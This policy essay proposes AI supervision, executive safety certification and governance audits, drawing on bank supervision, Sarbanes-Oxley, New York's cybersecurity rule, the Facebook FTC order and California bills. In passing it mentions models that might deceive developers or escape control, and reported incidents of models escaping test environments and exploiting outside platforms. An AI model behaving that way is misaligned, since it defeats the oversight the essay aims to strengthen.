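Examiners lowered the bank's management rating in 2022 and began work on an enforcement agreement, but had not finished it when the bank collapsed. The review concluded that supervisors did not fully understand the bank's weaknesses and did not make it act quickly enough to fix the ones they found. It partly blamed looser rules and a policy shift towards less assertive supervision, which led staff to collect more evidence before acting.

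The OCC and the FDIC instead cite the 2023 failures as a reason to concentrate on material financial risks and spend less time on processes. They have a point, because 31 findings can distract from the one that matters. But the vacant risk post and the altered models were also failures of governance, and they came before the run on the bank. The Swiss bank Credit Suisse had similar problems. Rosenbacke and colleagues recount that its supervisor voiced concerns for years and used many of its powers, but had not used the strongest ones by the time the bank collapsed in 2023.

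Tarullo suspects that such failures will recur even under leaders who want strong supervision. Senior officials can't easily check whether an examiner has judged a complicated bank correctly, so they standardise the work. Examiners then have less reason to use the judgement that makes supervision valuable, and they make needless demands of banks. A partial remedy for AI would be a legal deadline. If a developer had not corrected a serious finding within 90 days, the supervisor would have to issue an order or explain in writing why not.

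### Capture, staffing and secrecy

Examiners who spend years at one company may come to see its problems as its managers do, or hope to work there one day. This is a form of regulatory capture. Regulators can rotate examiners between companies, but Sanneh (2026), in *FDIC should rotate bank examiners to prevent 'capture': GAO*, reports that the FDIC still did not require this for the case managers on its supervisory teams. Because a new examiner needs time to understand a developer's systems, a regulator could replace only part of each team at a time.

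An industry-funded body has a related problem because it depends on money from the companies it oversees. The Council on Foreign Relations article compares such a body to the credit rating agencies that bond issuers paid before the 2008 crisis. FINRA's public governors must outnumber its industry representatives, but public governors can also acquire conflicts of interest. The article therefore recommends that AI companies not fund the people who define what counts as safe, although the companies could pay for shared testing equipment.

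Supervisors could also use their discretion for political ends. Some supporters of the new limits on MRAs hoped to prevent "debanking", in which examiners allegedly press banks to drop unpopular customers. An AI supervisor might similarly use a safety review to influence a chatbot's political answers. Wills would confine supervisors to the most serious risks, which would help if courts enforced the limit.

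A supervisor also needs staff who can understand the developer's work, but AI companies can pay such people far more than the government does. Wills hopes that the chance to make important decisions will attract some experts anyway, and fees on developers could fund higher salaries. Without enough staff, even a compulsory review can become a formality. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) makes this point about a proposed federal framework that would require CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, to evaluate models before release, but would let developers release them anyway if CAISI missed its deadline.

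Supervisors could also use AI. Tarullo thinks this may be the best hope for improving bank supervision, and a model could search an AI developer's logs far faster than a person could. But if a supervisor used Anthropic's model to examine Anthropic, a fault in the model might affect both the company's work and the inspection. Using several developers' models would reduce that risk.

Supervision costs the companies money too, and Hill warns that it may favour large firms that can absorb the expense. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, has dismissed Amodei's proposal as a "DMV for AI", a reference to the state offices that issue driving licences and are notorious for their queues. Amodei replied that regulation can help or hurt depending on what it contains (Fortune (2026)). Supervision could cause less delay than compulsory approval of every model, because examiners who already know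 a company can concentrate on what has changed.

An office with advance access to every leading model would be an obvious target for spies. Examiners could do the most sensitive work on the developer's premises, as auditors in Illinois may have to, and take away only their conclusions. Narayan suggests that states use an existing platform for financial regulators for confidential safety reports instead of building a new one.

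Secrecy also makes it hard for the public to judge the supervisors. Silicon Valley Bank's depositors did not know about its 31 open findings, and publishing them might have started the run sooner. An AI developer has no depositors whose withdrawals could make it fail in a day, so its supervisor could publish how many serious findings each company had left uncorrected, and for how long, without revealing how to exploit the weaknesses.

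## Should executives have to certify that safety controls work?

An executive at an AI company could truthfully certify that the company ran the tests it had promised and told its directors about the problems it found, but could not yet show that a frontier model is safe, because there is no accepted test for that. A law should therefore require executives to certify procedures and disclosures, and ask them for a reasoned opinion about the remaining risk.

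The main precedent is the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in 2002 after accounting scandals at Enron, WorldCom and other companies. It requires the chief executives and chief financial officers of public companies to certify the accuracy of their financial reports.

### What executives sign under Sarbanes-Oxley

| Section | Requirement |
|---|---|
| 302 | The chief executive and finance chief certify every quarterly and annual report |
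| 304 | Both repay a year's bonuses and profits from selling company shares if misconduct forces the company to correct its accounts |
| 404 | Managers assess the company's financial controls every year, and at larger companies the outside auditor reports on that assessment |
| 906 | Both officers sign a further statement with each report and face criminal penalties if they know the report is defective |

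Section 302, in the U.S. Code's *Title 15*, requires both officers to certify that they have reviewed the report and that, based on their knowledge, it contains no materially false or misleading statement and fairly presents the company's finances. They accept responsibility for internal controls, the procedures that keep accounts accurate, such as having a second person approve large payments. They must have evaluated these controls within the 90 days before the report. They must tell the auditors and the board's audit committee about significant weaknesses, and about any fraud, however small, by managers or by staff with an important role in the controls.

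The phrase "based on the officer's knowledge" protects an honest executive whose subordinates lied. But the officers also certify that they designed the controls so that important information would reach them. A chief executive who arranged never to hear bad news would therefore be signing a false statement about the controls, even if they did not know the accounts were wrong.

Section 404 adds an outside check but does not force a company to improve. A company may keep controls that its auditor considers weak, as long as it discloses the weakness, according to Coates and Srinivasan's *SOX after Ten Years* (2014). The pressure to fix them comes from investors and the risk of lawsuits. Companies with less than $75 million in publicly held shares are exempt from the auditor's report, as are many newer or low-revenue companies, according to *Sarbanes-Oxley Act* (2025), a report by GAO, Congress's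 audit agency. In 2026 the SEC proposed raising this threshold to $2 billion, according to Ideagen, a compliance software company.

Section 906, part of Title 18 of the U.S. Code, sets the criminal penalties. An officer who certifies a report knowing that it does not meet the legal requirements faces a fine of up to $1 million and up to 10 years in prison. If the officer does so wilfully, the limits are $5 million and 20 years.

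### The signatures below the signature

The chief executive of a company with 50 subsidiaries can't check every invoice. Many companies of this size therefore ask the head of each division to sign a statement about that division's figures, and the division heads ask their own managers to do the same. The Act does not require these statements, known as sub-certifications, but they help the two officers show that information reached them.

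Suppose an AI developer's chief executive had to certify every quarter that the company had run all the tests its framework requires. First, the engineer who ran the biological weapons tests would sign a statement that those tests were complete. The head of evaluations would sign a similar statement for the full set of tests, and the chief risk officer would sign that the results and any exceptions had reached the chief executive. If somebody had skipped a test to meet a launch date, one of these people would have to lie, refuse to sign or write the exception down.

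Such a chain might have helped OpenAI before the break-in at Hugging Face. A form at the end of June asking engineers to list unexplained network activity might have drawn attention to the traffic they had noticed in May. It would have worked only if somebody had thought to ask about network activity and the engineers had considered the traffic worth listing.

In a long chain of certifications, each person relies on the form from the person below, so if the engineer at the bottom misunderstands a result, everyone above may honestly certify something false.

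### Has Sarbanes-Oxley improved company accounts?

*The effect of SOX section 404* (Iliev, 2010) estimates the cost of that section by comparing companies just above the $75 million threshold, which had to comply in 2004, with companies just below it, which could wait. The two groups were otherwise similar, so a difference between them probably reflects the law. The comparison has to account for the companies that deliberately kept their value below the threshold.

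Compliance raised audit fees by 86%, or about $528,000 for an average company worth $135 million. Companies that complied also reported their earnings more conservatively, which suggests that managers were inflating them less. On balance, the section reduced the market value of small companies.

The costs later fell, partly because regulators relaxed the auditing standard in 2007. GAO found that audit fees rose by a median of $219,000, or 13%, in the year a company lost its exemption, but it does not treat its small sample as representative.

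However, Iliev's comparison provides almost no evidence about the effect of executives' signatures. Companies on both sides of the threshold had to certify their reports under sections 302 and 906, so the difference between them comes from the assessment and audit of controls. The signature rules applied to all public companies at once, which left researchers without a comparison group.

Coates and Srinivasan reviewed more than 120 studies of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act and concluded that financial reporting had probably improved, but found only weak evidence that the Act was the cause. In one of the more encouraging studies, the share of detected frauds that auditors uncovered rose from 6% to 24% after the Act. But stock exchanges had changed their own rules at about the same time, and investors had become more suspicious after Enron, both of which could also have contributed to the improvement.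 The review reached no conclusion on whether the Act's total benefits exceeded its costs. Part of the reason, according to the accounting firm Schneider Downs in its comments on the SEC's new proposal, is that audit fees are easier to count than prevented frauds.

Two other studies in the review are more worrying for anyone who wants to copy the Act. Only 32.4% of companies that had to make a material correction to their accounts had previously reported a material weakness in their controls. Some of the others may have had sound controls and made an unlucky mistake, but many evidently had problems that their managers had missed or hidden. Companies that had reported no weakness were then less likely to face shareholder lawsuits or SEC sanctions, or to lose their managers, than companies that had reported one. The researchers attributed this to managers who had reported nothing being able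 to claim plausibly that they hadn't known.

### Convictions

Convictions for false certification have been rare. Prosecutors have to prove that the executive knew the report was defective, and if they can prove that, they can often use ordinary fraud law instead.

The best-known trial under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act was that of Richard Scrushy, the first chief executive to be tried under it. He had founded HealthSouth, a chain of rehabilitation hospitals that overstated its earnings by about $2.7 billion. Several of his former finance chiefs testified that he knew about the fraud. His lawyers argued that the finance chiefs had hidden it from him, and in June 2005 an Alabama jury acquitted him of all charges. One of those finance chiefs, Weston Smith, had pleaded guilty to charges that included false certification, so the certification requirement did contribute to a conviction at HealthSouth,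 though not the chief executive's.

Section 304 avoids much of this difficulty because it does not require proof of what the executive knew. If misconduct leads to a correction of the accounts, the two officers lose their bonuses. An AI law could make executives repay a year's bonus if misconduct led to a materially false safety report. This seems fairer than prison for an executive who was careless but not dishonest, and it would give executives a reason to look for problems instead of avoiding them.

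### New York's cybersecurity certificate

New York's financial regulator already requires a certificate that is closer to what an AI law might need. New York DFS's *2023 DFS Cybersecurity Regulation* (2023) covers the banks, insurers and other financial companies that the department licenses. By 15 April each year, each company must file one of two documents:

- a certification that it materially complied with the regulation during the previous year, based on records sufficient to demonstrate this; or
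- an acknowledgement that it did not, which identifies every section it failed to comply with, describes the failure and gives a timetable for repairs or confirms that they are complete.

The highest-ranking executive and the chief information security officer must both sign, and the company must keep the supporting records for five years.

The New York State Department of Financial Services' original rule, which took effect in 2017, only gave companies the option of certifying compliance. The board's chair or a senior officer could sign the form "to the best of" their knowledge after reviewing reports and certifications from staff and outside vendors. An executive who knew of a gap could not complete the form honestly until the 2023 amendment added a way to do so.

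An acknowledgement does not protect the company from a fine. But when the department sets a penalty, it must consider the company's good faith and cooperation, and whether it provided false information. A company that admits a gap should therefore do better than one that hides it, the reverse of what researchers found under Sarbanes-Oxley. The outcome will depend on how the department uses its discretion.

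DIGIT, the department's AI office, could perhaps use its power to add reporting requirements and require a similar yearly filing from AI developers. A developer might argue in court that a personal certification goes beyond reporting.

### The Facebook privacy order

In 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion to settle claims that it had broken an earlier privacy order. Under the settlement, Mark Zuckerberg and the company's designated compliance officers must every quarter separately certify to the FTC, the US consumer protection agency, that Facebook is following its new privacy programme. Once a year they must also certify that it is complying with the whole settlement order. Vendors with access to users' data must also certify their own compliance every year, according to the legal publisher JD Supra.

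The compliance officers' signatures carry some weight because Zuckerberg can't dismiss the officers; only an independent privacy committee of the board can. If an officer refuses to sign, Zuckerberg has to fix the problem or explain to the FTC why a certificate is missing.

The FTC warned that a false certificate would expose the signers to individual penalties. But the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Stipulated Order for Civil Penalty, Monetary Judgment, and Injunctive Relief* (2019) defines the chief executive as acting "solely in his official capacity", so Zuckerberg's lawyers could have disputed whether he was personally liable.

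In both New York and the Facebook case, the signers certify compliance with fairly specific written rules. New York's regulation, for example, requires companies to test every year whether they can restore critical data from backups, and an executive can find out whether the test was done. Much of what an AI developer would like to promise about its models is harder to check.

### The signed statement in SB 1047

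An earlier draft of California's 2024 bill SB 1047 would have required AI developers to certify their compliance every year under penalty of perjury, according to LegiPlex. Opponents attacked this provision, but the Brookings commentary *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) argued that they had misrepresented what perjury means. Perjury requires a deliberate falsehood, so an engineer who made an honest mistake about a model would not have committed it.

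Legislators removed the perjury penalty that August and renamed the certifications "statements of compliance", according to Calvin, in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*. The governor vetoed the bill the next month. In the final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), the chief technology officer or a more senior officer would have signed a yearly statement to the attorney general. It had to include:

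- an assessment of the critical harms the model might cause or enable, such as mass casualties from a biological weapon;
- an assessment of the risk that the developer's safety protocol would be insufficient even if the developer followed it;
- a description of how the signer had verified compliance, including the documents reviewed, the tests performed and any outsiders relied on.

This was a sensible design because it required the officer to discuss how the company's precautions might fail, but not to declare the model safe. An officer who had read only a two-page summary would have had to disclose that.

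The bill had weaknesses too. A chief technology officer may lead the work that creates the risk, and nobody independent of that work also had to sign. The main civil penalty applied only if a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, so a false statement about a skipped test might have brought no fine under that clause if nothing went wrong. The attorney general could still have sought a court order, and California's general law on false documents would still have applied.

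None of the three state laws on frontier AI requires an executive to certify that safety controls work, though in Illinois the lead auditor will sign the audit report. The federal FRONTIER Act would also rely on outside checks rather than executive certification. The EU's declaration of conformity for high-risk AI covers a product such as hiring software, not a frontier developer's control of catastrophic risk.

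### What could an AI safety certificate truthfully claim?

A finance chief can certify that accounts are fair because accountants have agreed on detailed rules for counting revenue and debt. AI developers have no comparable rules for most safety questions. The table lists claims a certificate might contain, from easiest to hardest to check.

| Draft claim | Evidence for it | Is there an accepted test? |
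|---|---|---|
| The company followed its published framework this year, except in the cases listed | Release records, minutes | Yes, where the framework is specific |
| Staff ran every required test before each release, and the signer has read the results | Test logs and reports | Yes |
| The risk executive received the staff and computing power requested, or the shortfall is listed | Budgets, written requests | Yes |
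| The signer has told the board and the auditor about every serious incident and weakness known to the signer | Incident log, board papers | Partly; nobody can directly check what a person knows |
| Outside experts failed to defeat the safeguards in the tests described | Reports that state the time and budget allowed | Yes for the result; no for whether the tests were hard enough |
| The model cannot significantly help someone build a biological weapon | Capability tests, trials with novices | No |
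| The model will not deceive its developers or escape their control | Behavioural tests, monitoring | No |
| The remaining catastrophic risk is acceptable | Expert judgement | No; there is no agreed measure or limit |

On the last three claims, an executive can honestly give an opinion and the reasons for it, but not a guarantee. In the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, for example, OpenAI did not have the evidence to certify that the model lacked long-range autonomy. It could truthfully have certified that it had found no such autonomy in indirect tests and that it had no definitive test. Outsiders would have learned more from that than from a confident assurance.

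Requiring executives to certify that the risk is acceptable could do harm. A careful executive might refuse, and the company could give the job to someone less careful. Or lawyers might add qualifications until the statement committed nobody to anything.

### Would a signature change decisions?

The case for certification depends more on getting executives to pay attention to safety controls than on making them fear prison. A chief executive who has to sign a certification has a reason to ask beforehand whether anyone skipped a test. This gives the evaluation team a regular chance to raise problems with someone who can fix them.

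A second signature could also give the person who monitors risk more influence. A risk executive who couldn't veto a release could still alert the regulator to a disagreement by refusing to sign. This would matter more at Meta, whose Director of Alignment and Risk works under the executive in charge of building the models, than at Anthropic, where the chief executive already needs the Responsible Scaling Officer's approval. The signer would need protection against dismissal, as under the Facebook order, because otherwise the company could appoint someone more willing to sign.

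However, requiring a signature encourages people to protect themselves. Managers may demand forms from everyone below them, and evaluators may spend time documenting old tests instead of designing better ones. Company directors interviewed for a study that Coates and Srinivasan discuss thought that Sarbanes-Oxley had strengthened audit committees, but worried that the focus on compliance took attention away from managing risk. This could be a serious problem at an AI developer, where few people know how to test for dangerous capabilities.

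Critics of Sarbanes-Oxley also predicted that frightened executives would avoid worthwhile risks. Some studies did find that American companies invested less after 2002. A later study compared companies on either side of the $75 million line and found the same decline among exempt companies. The decline had also begun by 1999, so the Act probably did not cause it. For frontier AI, part of the purpose of certification would be to make executives somewhat more cautious before a release.

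Ignorance is a harder problem, because a developer that never tests for a dangerous capability can truthfully report that it knows of none. The certificate should therefore list the tests the company considered but did not run, with the reasons. An auditor could compare this list with what other developers test for. The regulator would also have to treat an admitted gap much more leniently than a concealed one. Otherwise, executives would learn to hide gaps, like the managers who kept quiet about weak financial controls.

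Under SB 1047, the first signed statement for a model was due up to 30 days after its release, when people might already have been misusing the model for weeks. If an executive instead had to sign a short certificate, limited to claims that someone can check, before each major release, there would still be time to delay the launch.

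## Do mandated governance structures reduce harm or only produce paperwork?

Mandated governance structures have reduced harm in some fields, usually modestly and mainly where companies expected somebody to check on them. The best studies concern pollution, food safety and equal employment, where researchers could count results every year. No comparable study exists for rare catastrophes, so an outsider assessing an AI developer's structures has to examine whether they affect its decisions.

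### Pollution planning laws

In the 1990s, 14 American states required factories to plan how to use or release fewer toxic chemicals. Bennear (2007), in *Are management-based regulations effective*, followed about 31,000 manufacturing plants across the country and compared those under planning laws with the rest. The plants that had to plan cut their toxic releases by more and were more likely to change their production to create less waste. Later summaries report that the additional reduction was about 30% and that the effect faded after roughly six years.

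This is the strongest evidence for management-based regulation, partly because laws such as the one in Massachusetts required so little. The laws probably worked because wasted chemicals cost money, so some managers who had to look for waste found savings. That would also explain why the effect faded, since a plant can find the cheapest savings only once.

However, the plants reported their own releases. A working paper, *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior*, points out that closer monitoring could make reported releases rise or fall, depending on whether regulators can verify the reports. Plants also don't have to report a chemical unless they use more than a set amount of it. Bennear later estimated that up to 40% of the decline in reported releases in Massachusetts might have come from plants dropping below that threshold. AI laws have similar thresholds, so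 a developer that classified fewer events as critical safety incidents would appear to have become safer.

### Food safety plans

Evidence on mandatory food safety plans is mixed. The US Food and Drug Administration required juice makers to adopt them in the early 2000s. Minor and Parrett (2017), in *The economic impact of the Food and Drug Administration’s Final Juice HACCP*, used official outbreak records from 1998 to 2008 to compare the change in the regulated group with the change in an unregulated one. They estimate that the rule prevented 462 to 508 illnesses a year.

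The plan may not be what prevented the illnesses. According to the Mercatus Center's *Federal Regulation of Food Safety*, a critical account from a free-market research centre, the solution for juice was pasteurisation. The rule also set a performance standard, requiring producers to treat juice so that it contained about 100,000 times fewer dangerous microbes, and the study can't separate the effect of this standard from that of the planning. The FDA expected the rule to cost $23 million a year after the first year. If that figure and the estimate of illnesses prevented are both right, each prevented illness cost roughly $45,000 to $50,000.

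The Department of Agriculture said in 1995 that it could not predict how well its planning rule for meat and poultry would work. It calculated that the rule would pay for itself if it reduced foodborne illness by 14% to 17%. By 2003 the department's economists estimated a reduction of 20%, according to *History, development, and current status of food safety systems worldwide*.

*Visual Analytics for Epidemiologists* compared hospital admissions for salmonella among Americans aged 65 and over before and after chicken plants began to adopt the plans in 1997, and found no such change. Admissions were already falling by 0.0009 cases per million people a week, and they continued to fall at exactly that rate. The comparison is fairly crude, since it has no control group and people also catch salmonella from eggs and vegetables. But it shows how easily a regulator could take credit for an improvement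 that was already under way.

Sweden's experience is equally hard to interpret. Feed factories began voluntarily monitoring salmonella under safety plans in 1984, and the plans became compulsory in 1991. *The Importance of Hazard Analysis by Critical Control Point* reports that the number of infected chicken flocks barely changed for four years after 1984 and then fell considerably. But in 1984 the state also made flock testing compulsory and stopped compensating farmers for infected flocks. The compensation had covered 90% of their costs, so losing it gave farmers a strong financial reason to buy clean feed.

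### Giving somebody the job

The most relevant study for a law about roles and committees is about diversity programmes in employment. *Best Practices or Best Guesses* (Kalev, Dobbin and Kelly, 2006) combined federal data on the workforces of 708 private workplaces from 1971 to 2002 with a survey of when each employer adopted various programmes. It compared each workplace with itself over time, which removes the effect of stable differences between employers, such as a lasting commitment to equality. It also controlled for changes in the economy, the law and the supply of workers.

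The table shows how the odds that a manager belonged to each group changed after an employer adopted each measure. A dash means the study found no statistically significant change.

| Measure | White women | Black women | Black men |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affirmative action plan, with goals and a responsible person | +9% | – | +4% |
| Diversity committee | +19% | +27% | +12% |
| Full-time diversity staff | +11% | +13% | +14% |
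| Diversity training for managers | – | −7% | – |
| Rating managers on diversity | +6% | – | −8% |
| Networking programmes | +8% | – | −9% |
| Mentoring programmes | – | +24% | – |

Giving a person or committee responsibility produced broader gains than training did, but the gains were small in absolute terms. In the average workplace that set up a committee, black women's share of management rose from 1.4% to 1.8%. Some other programmes also worked better at employers that had made somebody responsible. Training, for instance, was followed by gains for white women at those employers but not elsewhere.

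The study also compared the effects of a legal duty and an inspection. Federal contractors must have an affirmative action plan and appoint an official with authority, resources and access to top management, similar to the head of compliance required by the Digital Services Act. Winning a federal contract did not by itself increase diversity among managers. But after the government reviewed a contractor's compliance, the odds of a manager being a white woman rose by about 8%, as did the odds of a manager being a black man.

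Employers were not randomly assigned to these measures, so a company might have set up a committee because it was already changing. The results did hold up when Kalev and colleagues looked only at employers that eventually adopted each measure. Few employers had full-time diversity staff or a committee, and many of those that did had chosen to. A company that creates a committee only because the law demands it may care less about the result. The affirmative action plan, the measure the law most directly required, had weaker effects than diversity staff or a committee. The data cover everyone from junior managers upwards, so they can't show whether any of these people reached positions of real power.

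### When companies keep their promises

Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, studied American industrial plants subject to the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003. Some had promised to police themselves under a federal programme that reduced penalties for companies that found and disclosed their own violations. The study tested which plants improved afterwards. Plants were more likely to keep their promise if regulators closely watched them and their competitors, and if the plants had promised without being explicitly threatened with punishment. Plants with a poor record were much less likely to keep it. Short and Toffel conclude that self-regulation can be useful but cannot replace ordinary enforcement.

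The result about threats is slightly awkward for supporters of mandates, because a mandate is a threat. It may mean that a company forced into a commitment does the minimum. But plants that volunteer without pressure probably differ in other ways too, such as having managers who care more about the environment, and the study can't entirely rule out that these differences explain the result.

Private standards follow a similar pattern. Christmann and Taylor (2005), in *Firm Self-Regulation Through International Certifiable Standards*, found that Chinese companies with ISO certificates chose how fully to comply based on their own capabilities, how closely customers monitored them and the sanctions they expected from those customers. Two companies could therefore hold the same certificate and behave differently. Developers that cite ISO/IEC 42001 may also vary in how fully they comply with it.

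The American chemical industry's Responsible Care programme shows what can happen without any checks. It required managers to assess accident risks, write an emergency plan, train employees and inform neighbours, but set no level of safety for a plant to reach (Coglianese and Nash, *Management-Based Strategies*, 2006). In 2000 Andrew King and Michael Lenox found that members were reducing their pollution more slowly than comparable companies outside the programme. At the time, it had no outside verification and no real penalties. Some companies may have joined mainly because they needed a better reputation.

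Evidence on bank supervision also fits this pattern, since more examiner time was associated with safer loans. None of these studies shows that outside checking is always enough, but a governance structure without it seems unlikely to reduce harm.

### Structures built for appearance

The sociologist Lauren Edelman explained why companies might build structures that do little. In a 1992 article, she studied how 346 organisations had responded to American civil rights law, which banned discrimination without specifying what employers had to do to comply. Many employers created equal opportunity offices and grievance procedures, which showed that they were paying attention to the law but left managers largely free to hire and promote as before.

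Symbolic compliance of this kind can occur even when people are sincere. In an example from Kalev and colleagues, an academic department may sincerely adopt open job advertisements while its chair still asks friends to suggest candidates.

Edelman's more troubling claim is that human resources staff and lawyers spread the new structures from company to company until they look like normal good practice, and that judges then start to treat them as evidence that an employer did not discriminate, without asking whether they work. Companies thus, in effect, help to define what the law requires of them. In 2011 Edelman and her colleagues examined 1,024 federal court opinions from 1965 to 1999 and found that judges had become more deferential to such structures over time.

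In 2003, the law professor Kimberly Krawiec extended the criticism to corporate compliance in general, calling the result "cosmetic compliance". American law often reduces a company's punishment if it has a compliance programme, but a court can check that a code of conduct and a training schedule exist much more easily than it can check whether they work. A company therefore has a reason to buy the visible parts, and lawyers, consultants and compliance officers benefit from selling them. The public could end up worse off than with no programme, because the company spends money on it and faces a smaller penalty when it breaks the law.

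Critics and supporters disagree less than they appear to. Edelman and Stephen Petterson found that equal opportunity departments did not increase diversity on their own, but they expanded recruitment programmes, which did. Kalev and colleagues found gains from diversity staff even after accounting for such programmes. Both findings suggest that an office can matter if it changes how managers work. The critics are most persuasive about incentives, since organisations will tend to create structures without making them effective if the law rewards them just for having one.

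California may soon test Edelman's warning. SB 813, signed in 2026, lets AI developers volunteer for assessment by a state-approved private verifier. If someone later sues the developer, the assessment is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" its liability (quoted in Moses 2026, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*). Judges can therefore examine the developer's actual practices instead of relying on the assessment alone. It is uncertain whether they will, because employment judges had the same freedom and used it less over time.

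### Why the findings may not carry over to catastrophes

The pollution result may overstate how much a duty to plan can reduce catastrophic risk, because factories could save money by acting on their plans, while AI developers usually have much less commercial reason to act on theirs.

There will also be too few catastrophes to measure a law's effect on them. Suppose ten developers each have a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe in any year, and a new law halves it. Over ten years, the chance of no catastrophe is about 37% without the law (0.99 to the power of 100) and 61% with it, so a decade without a catastrophe would be only weak evidence that the law worked. Bennear had tens of thousands of plants to compare, but researchers studying AI laws will have only a few developers and no good comparison group, because the same developers are subject to all the main laws.

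Counting small failures can give a misleading picture of whether governance rules prevent serious ones. In March 2005 an explosion at BP's oil refinery in Texas City killed 15 people. The refinery was subject to the federal rule on chemical process safety, which requires companies to analyse hazards and plan for them. An independent panel led by James Baker, the former secretary of state, found that BP had treated falling rates of personal injury as a sign that its industrial processes were safe. Slips and burns have different causes from explosions. An AI developer could make the same mistake if it treated a fall in rude or inaccurate answers as evidence that it could control an autonomous agent.

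Near misses are more informative when they share a cause with the catastrophe. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) refers to dozens of recent incidents in which models escaped test environments and exploited weaknesses on outside platforms. Researchers could track how many such incidents occur, how quickly the developer notices and whether the same weakness recurs. But good governance may raise the number reported at first, because people report more incidents when they feel safe doing so. Officials would need some way to verify the reports, as with the toxic releases.

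A law's average effect matters less for frontier AI than for factories. A planning law that improves most factories by a third is a success even if the worst ones ignore it, but one careless AI developer could cause the catastrophe that the law was meant to prevent. For AI, the finding that plants with poor records rarely kept their promises is therefore more important than the average improvement.

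None of this is evidence that governance mandates fail to prevent rare harms. There is some reason for optimism. In the study by Kalev and colleagues, assigning responsibility worked by keeping a goal from getting lost among managers' other targets, and preventing a catastrophe is the kind of goal that gets lost. But a legislature that adopts such a mandate for AI is relying on an analogy.

### Design and operation

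If outcomes can't show whether a structure works, an outsider has to test the structure directly. Financial auditors do this in two stages. They test a control's design by asking whether it would prevent or detect the problem if competent people with enough authority followed it. They test its operation by checking whether the people responsible follow it and have the necessary competence and authority.

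A well-designed rule can fail in practice, and a rule that is followed perfectly can be badly designed. For example, a company might require two managers to approve any payment over $10,000. If one manager gives the other a password, one person can make both approvals, and an auditor who reads only the policy will miss it. Staff might also avoid the rule by splitting a $30,000 payment into four, which an auditor who only counts signatures won't notice.

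To test whether a control is carried out in practice, auditors mainly question people, watch them work, inspect records and repeat the control themselves to see whether they get the same result. American auditing standards do not accept questioning alone as enough evidence, because people who don't follow the rules will usually say they do.

### Testing the right to delay a release

Suppose a developer's framework lets its chief risk officer delay any major release for up to 14 days. An auditor would start with the design:

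- Does "release" include use inside the company, previews for selected customers and large updates to an existing model?
- How long before a launch must the officer receive the test results?
- Who can overrule a delay, and does the board find out?
- Can engineers technically launch the model without the officer's approval?
- What happens when the officer is on holiday?

A rule that lets an officer delay a release is easy to avoid if it covers only "major" releases and the head of research decides which ones are major. A 14-day delay is also too short if the test needed to investigate the officer's concern takes a month.

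The auditor then tests whether the control works in practice. A bank may have millions of payments, so an auditor can examine only a sample, but a developer might have nine major releases in a year, and the auditor can examine all of them. For each release, the auditor finds out when the tests finished, when the officer received the results and approved the launch, and when the model became available. If the officer received the results a week before launch for seven releases and the evening before for the other two, the control failed twice, even though the officer signed a form for all nine.

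The auditor should also confirm that the officer approved the model that the company released. *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (Transformer, 2026) reports that OpenAI changed its safeguards for GPT-5.5 after a problem emerged, and that the UK's AI Security Institute was then unable to test properly whether the final version worked. OpenAI said its own outside testers had confirmed that this version blocked all verified severe attempts to misuse the model for hacking, which may well be true, but the institute could not verify it. A risk officer who had approved the earlier safeguards would similarly have been unable to say whether the final ones worked.

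Several kinds of record would help to show whether the right to delay works.

| Record | What it could show | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Times of test results, approval and launch | Whether the officer had time to object | Staff may have shared results informally before the official date |
| Written objections and the replies | Whether managers answered the substance | People may avoid writing down serious disagreements |
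| Launch dates before and after an objection | Whether an objection changed the plan | Launches also slip for technical reasons, and managers can add spare days to the schedule |
| Decisions to overrule the officer, with board minutes | Whether the directors knew | Minutes may record a discussion that lasted two minutes |
| Permissions in the software that releases models | Whether a launch needs the officer's approval | An emergency route may bypass it |
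| The officer's budget, pay and contract | Whether objecting is costly for the officer | A secure officer may still agree with everything |
| Private interviews with evaluators | Whether staff expect the officer to listen | Unhappy employees may exaggerate, and loyal ones may say nothing |

Each record is weak evidence by itself, but several are hard to falsify consistently. If the minutes describe a vigorous debate about a model, the auditor should be able to find an objection from before the meeting, a reply from after it, and evaluators who remember the debate.

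An officer who never delays anything is the hardest case to judge. An auditor could look for launches that teams postponed before asking for approval, which would suggest that they expect real scrutiny. With the board's agreement, the auditor could also run a drill by adding a fictitious test result to the file for a practice release. The result would show that a model gives dangerous help with a pathogen. If the officer approved the file, the auditor would have better evidence about the review than a year of signatures provides. Staff who knew about the drill would behave better than usual, so the auditor should tell as few people as possible.

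### What can California's officials verify?

*Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report whose lead writer is Scott Singer, is a guide to implementing SB 53. It describes the law as a response to a dilemma: AI changes so fast that early rules may entrench bad policy, but waiting for better evidence could expose the public to serious harm. SB 53 is meant to produce that evidence by combining companies' disclosures with checks by government bodies.

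California's arrangements for verifying what companies say are much less developed than those that rely on trust. Without visiting a company, officials can compare its framework with its model reports, and its account of an incident with other people's accounts. These comparisons mostly test design and consistency. To check the risk officer's right to delay, for example, officials could read the rule and see whether the model report mentions an approval, but they would not routinely see records of timing, objections or overruled decisions.

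An employee's complaint could lead the attorney general to investigate and demand such records. But a company with a weak risk officer and contented employees might never attract attention. ARI argues in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) that without a strong requirement for outside verification, officials may enforce the law only in fairly egregious cases. ARI campaigns for stricter rules, but its argument here follows directly from what officials can see.

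California can improve its oversight without a new statute. The Carnegie report lists open questions about how detailed frameworks should be and how officials should sort the information they receive about incidents. More detailed frameworks would help because an investigator could check a specific promise, such as one that the risk officer will receive test results five working days before a launch. The report also calls for California to strengthen its network of evaluators and ensure that companies report enough about serious incidents.

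On 18 November 2026, California's government proposed going much further by setting baseline standards for AI companies and requiring independent testing and verification throughout training, development and deployment. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the proposals include independent monitors inside the laboratories, who could watch a control operate instead of having to work out a year later how it operated. The legislature has not enacted these recommendations.

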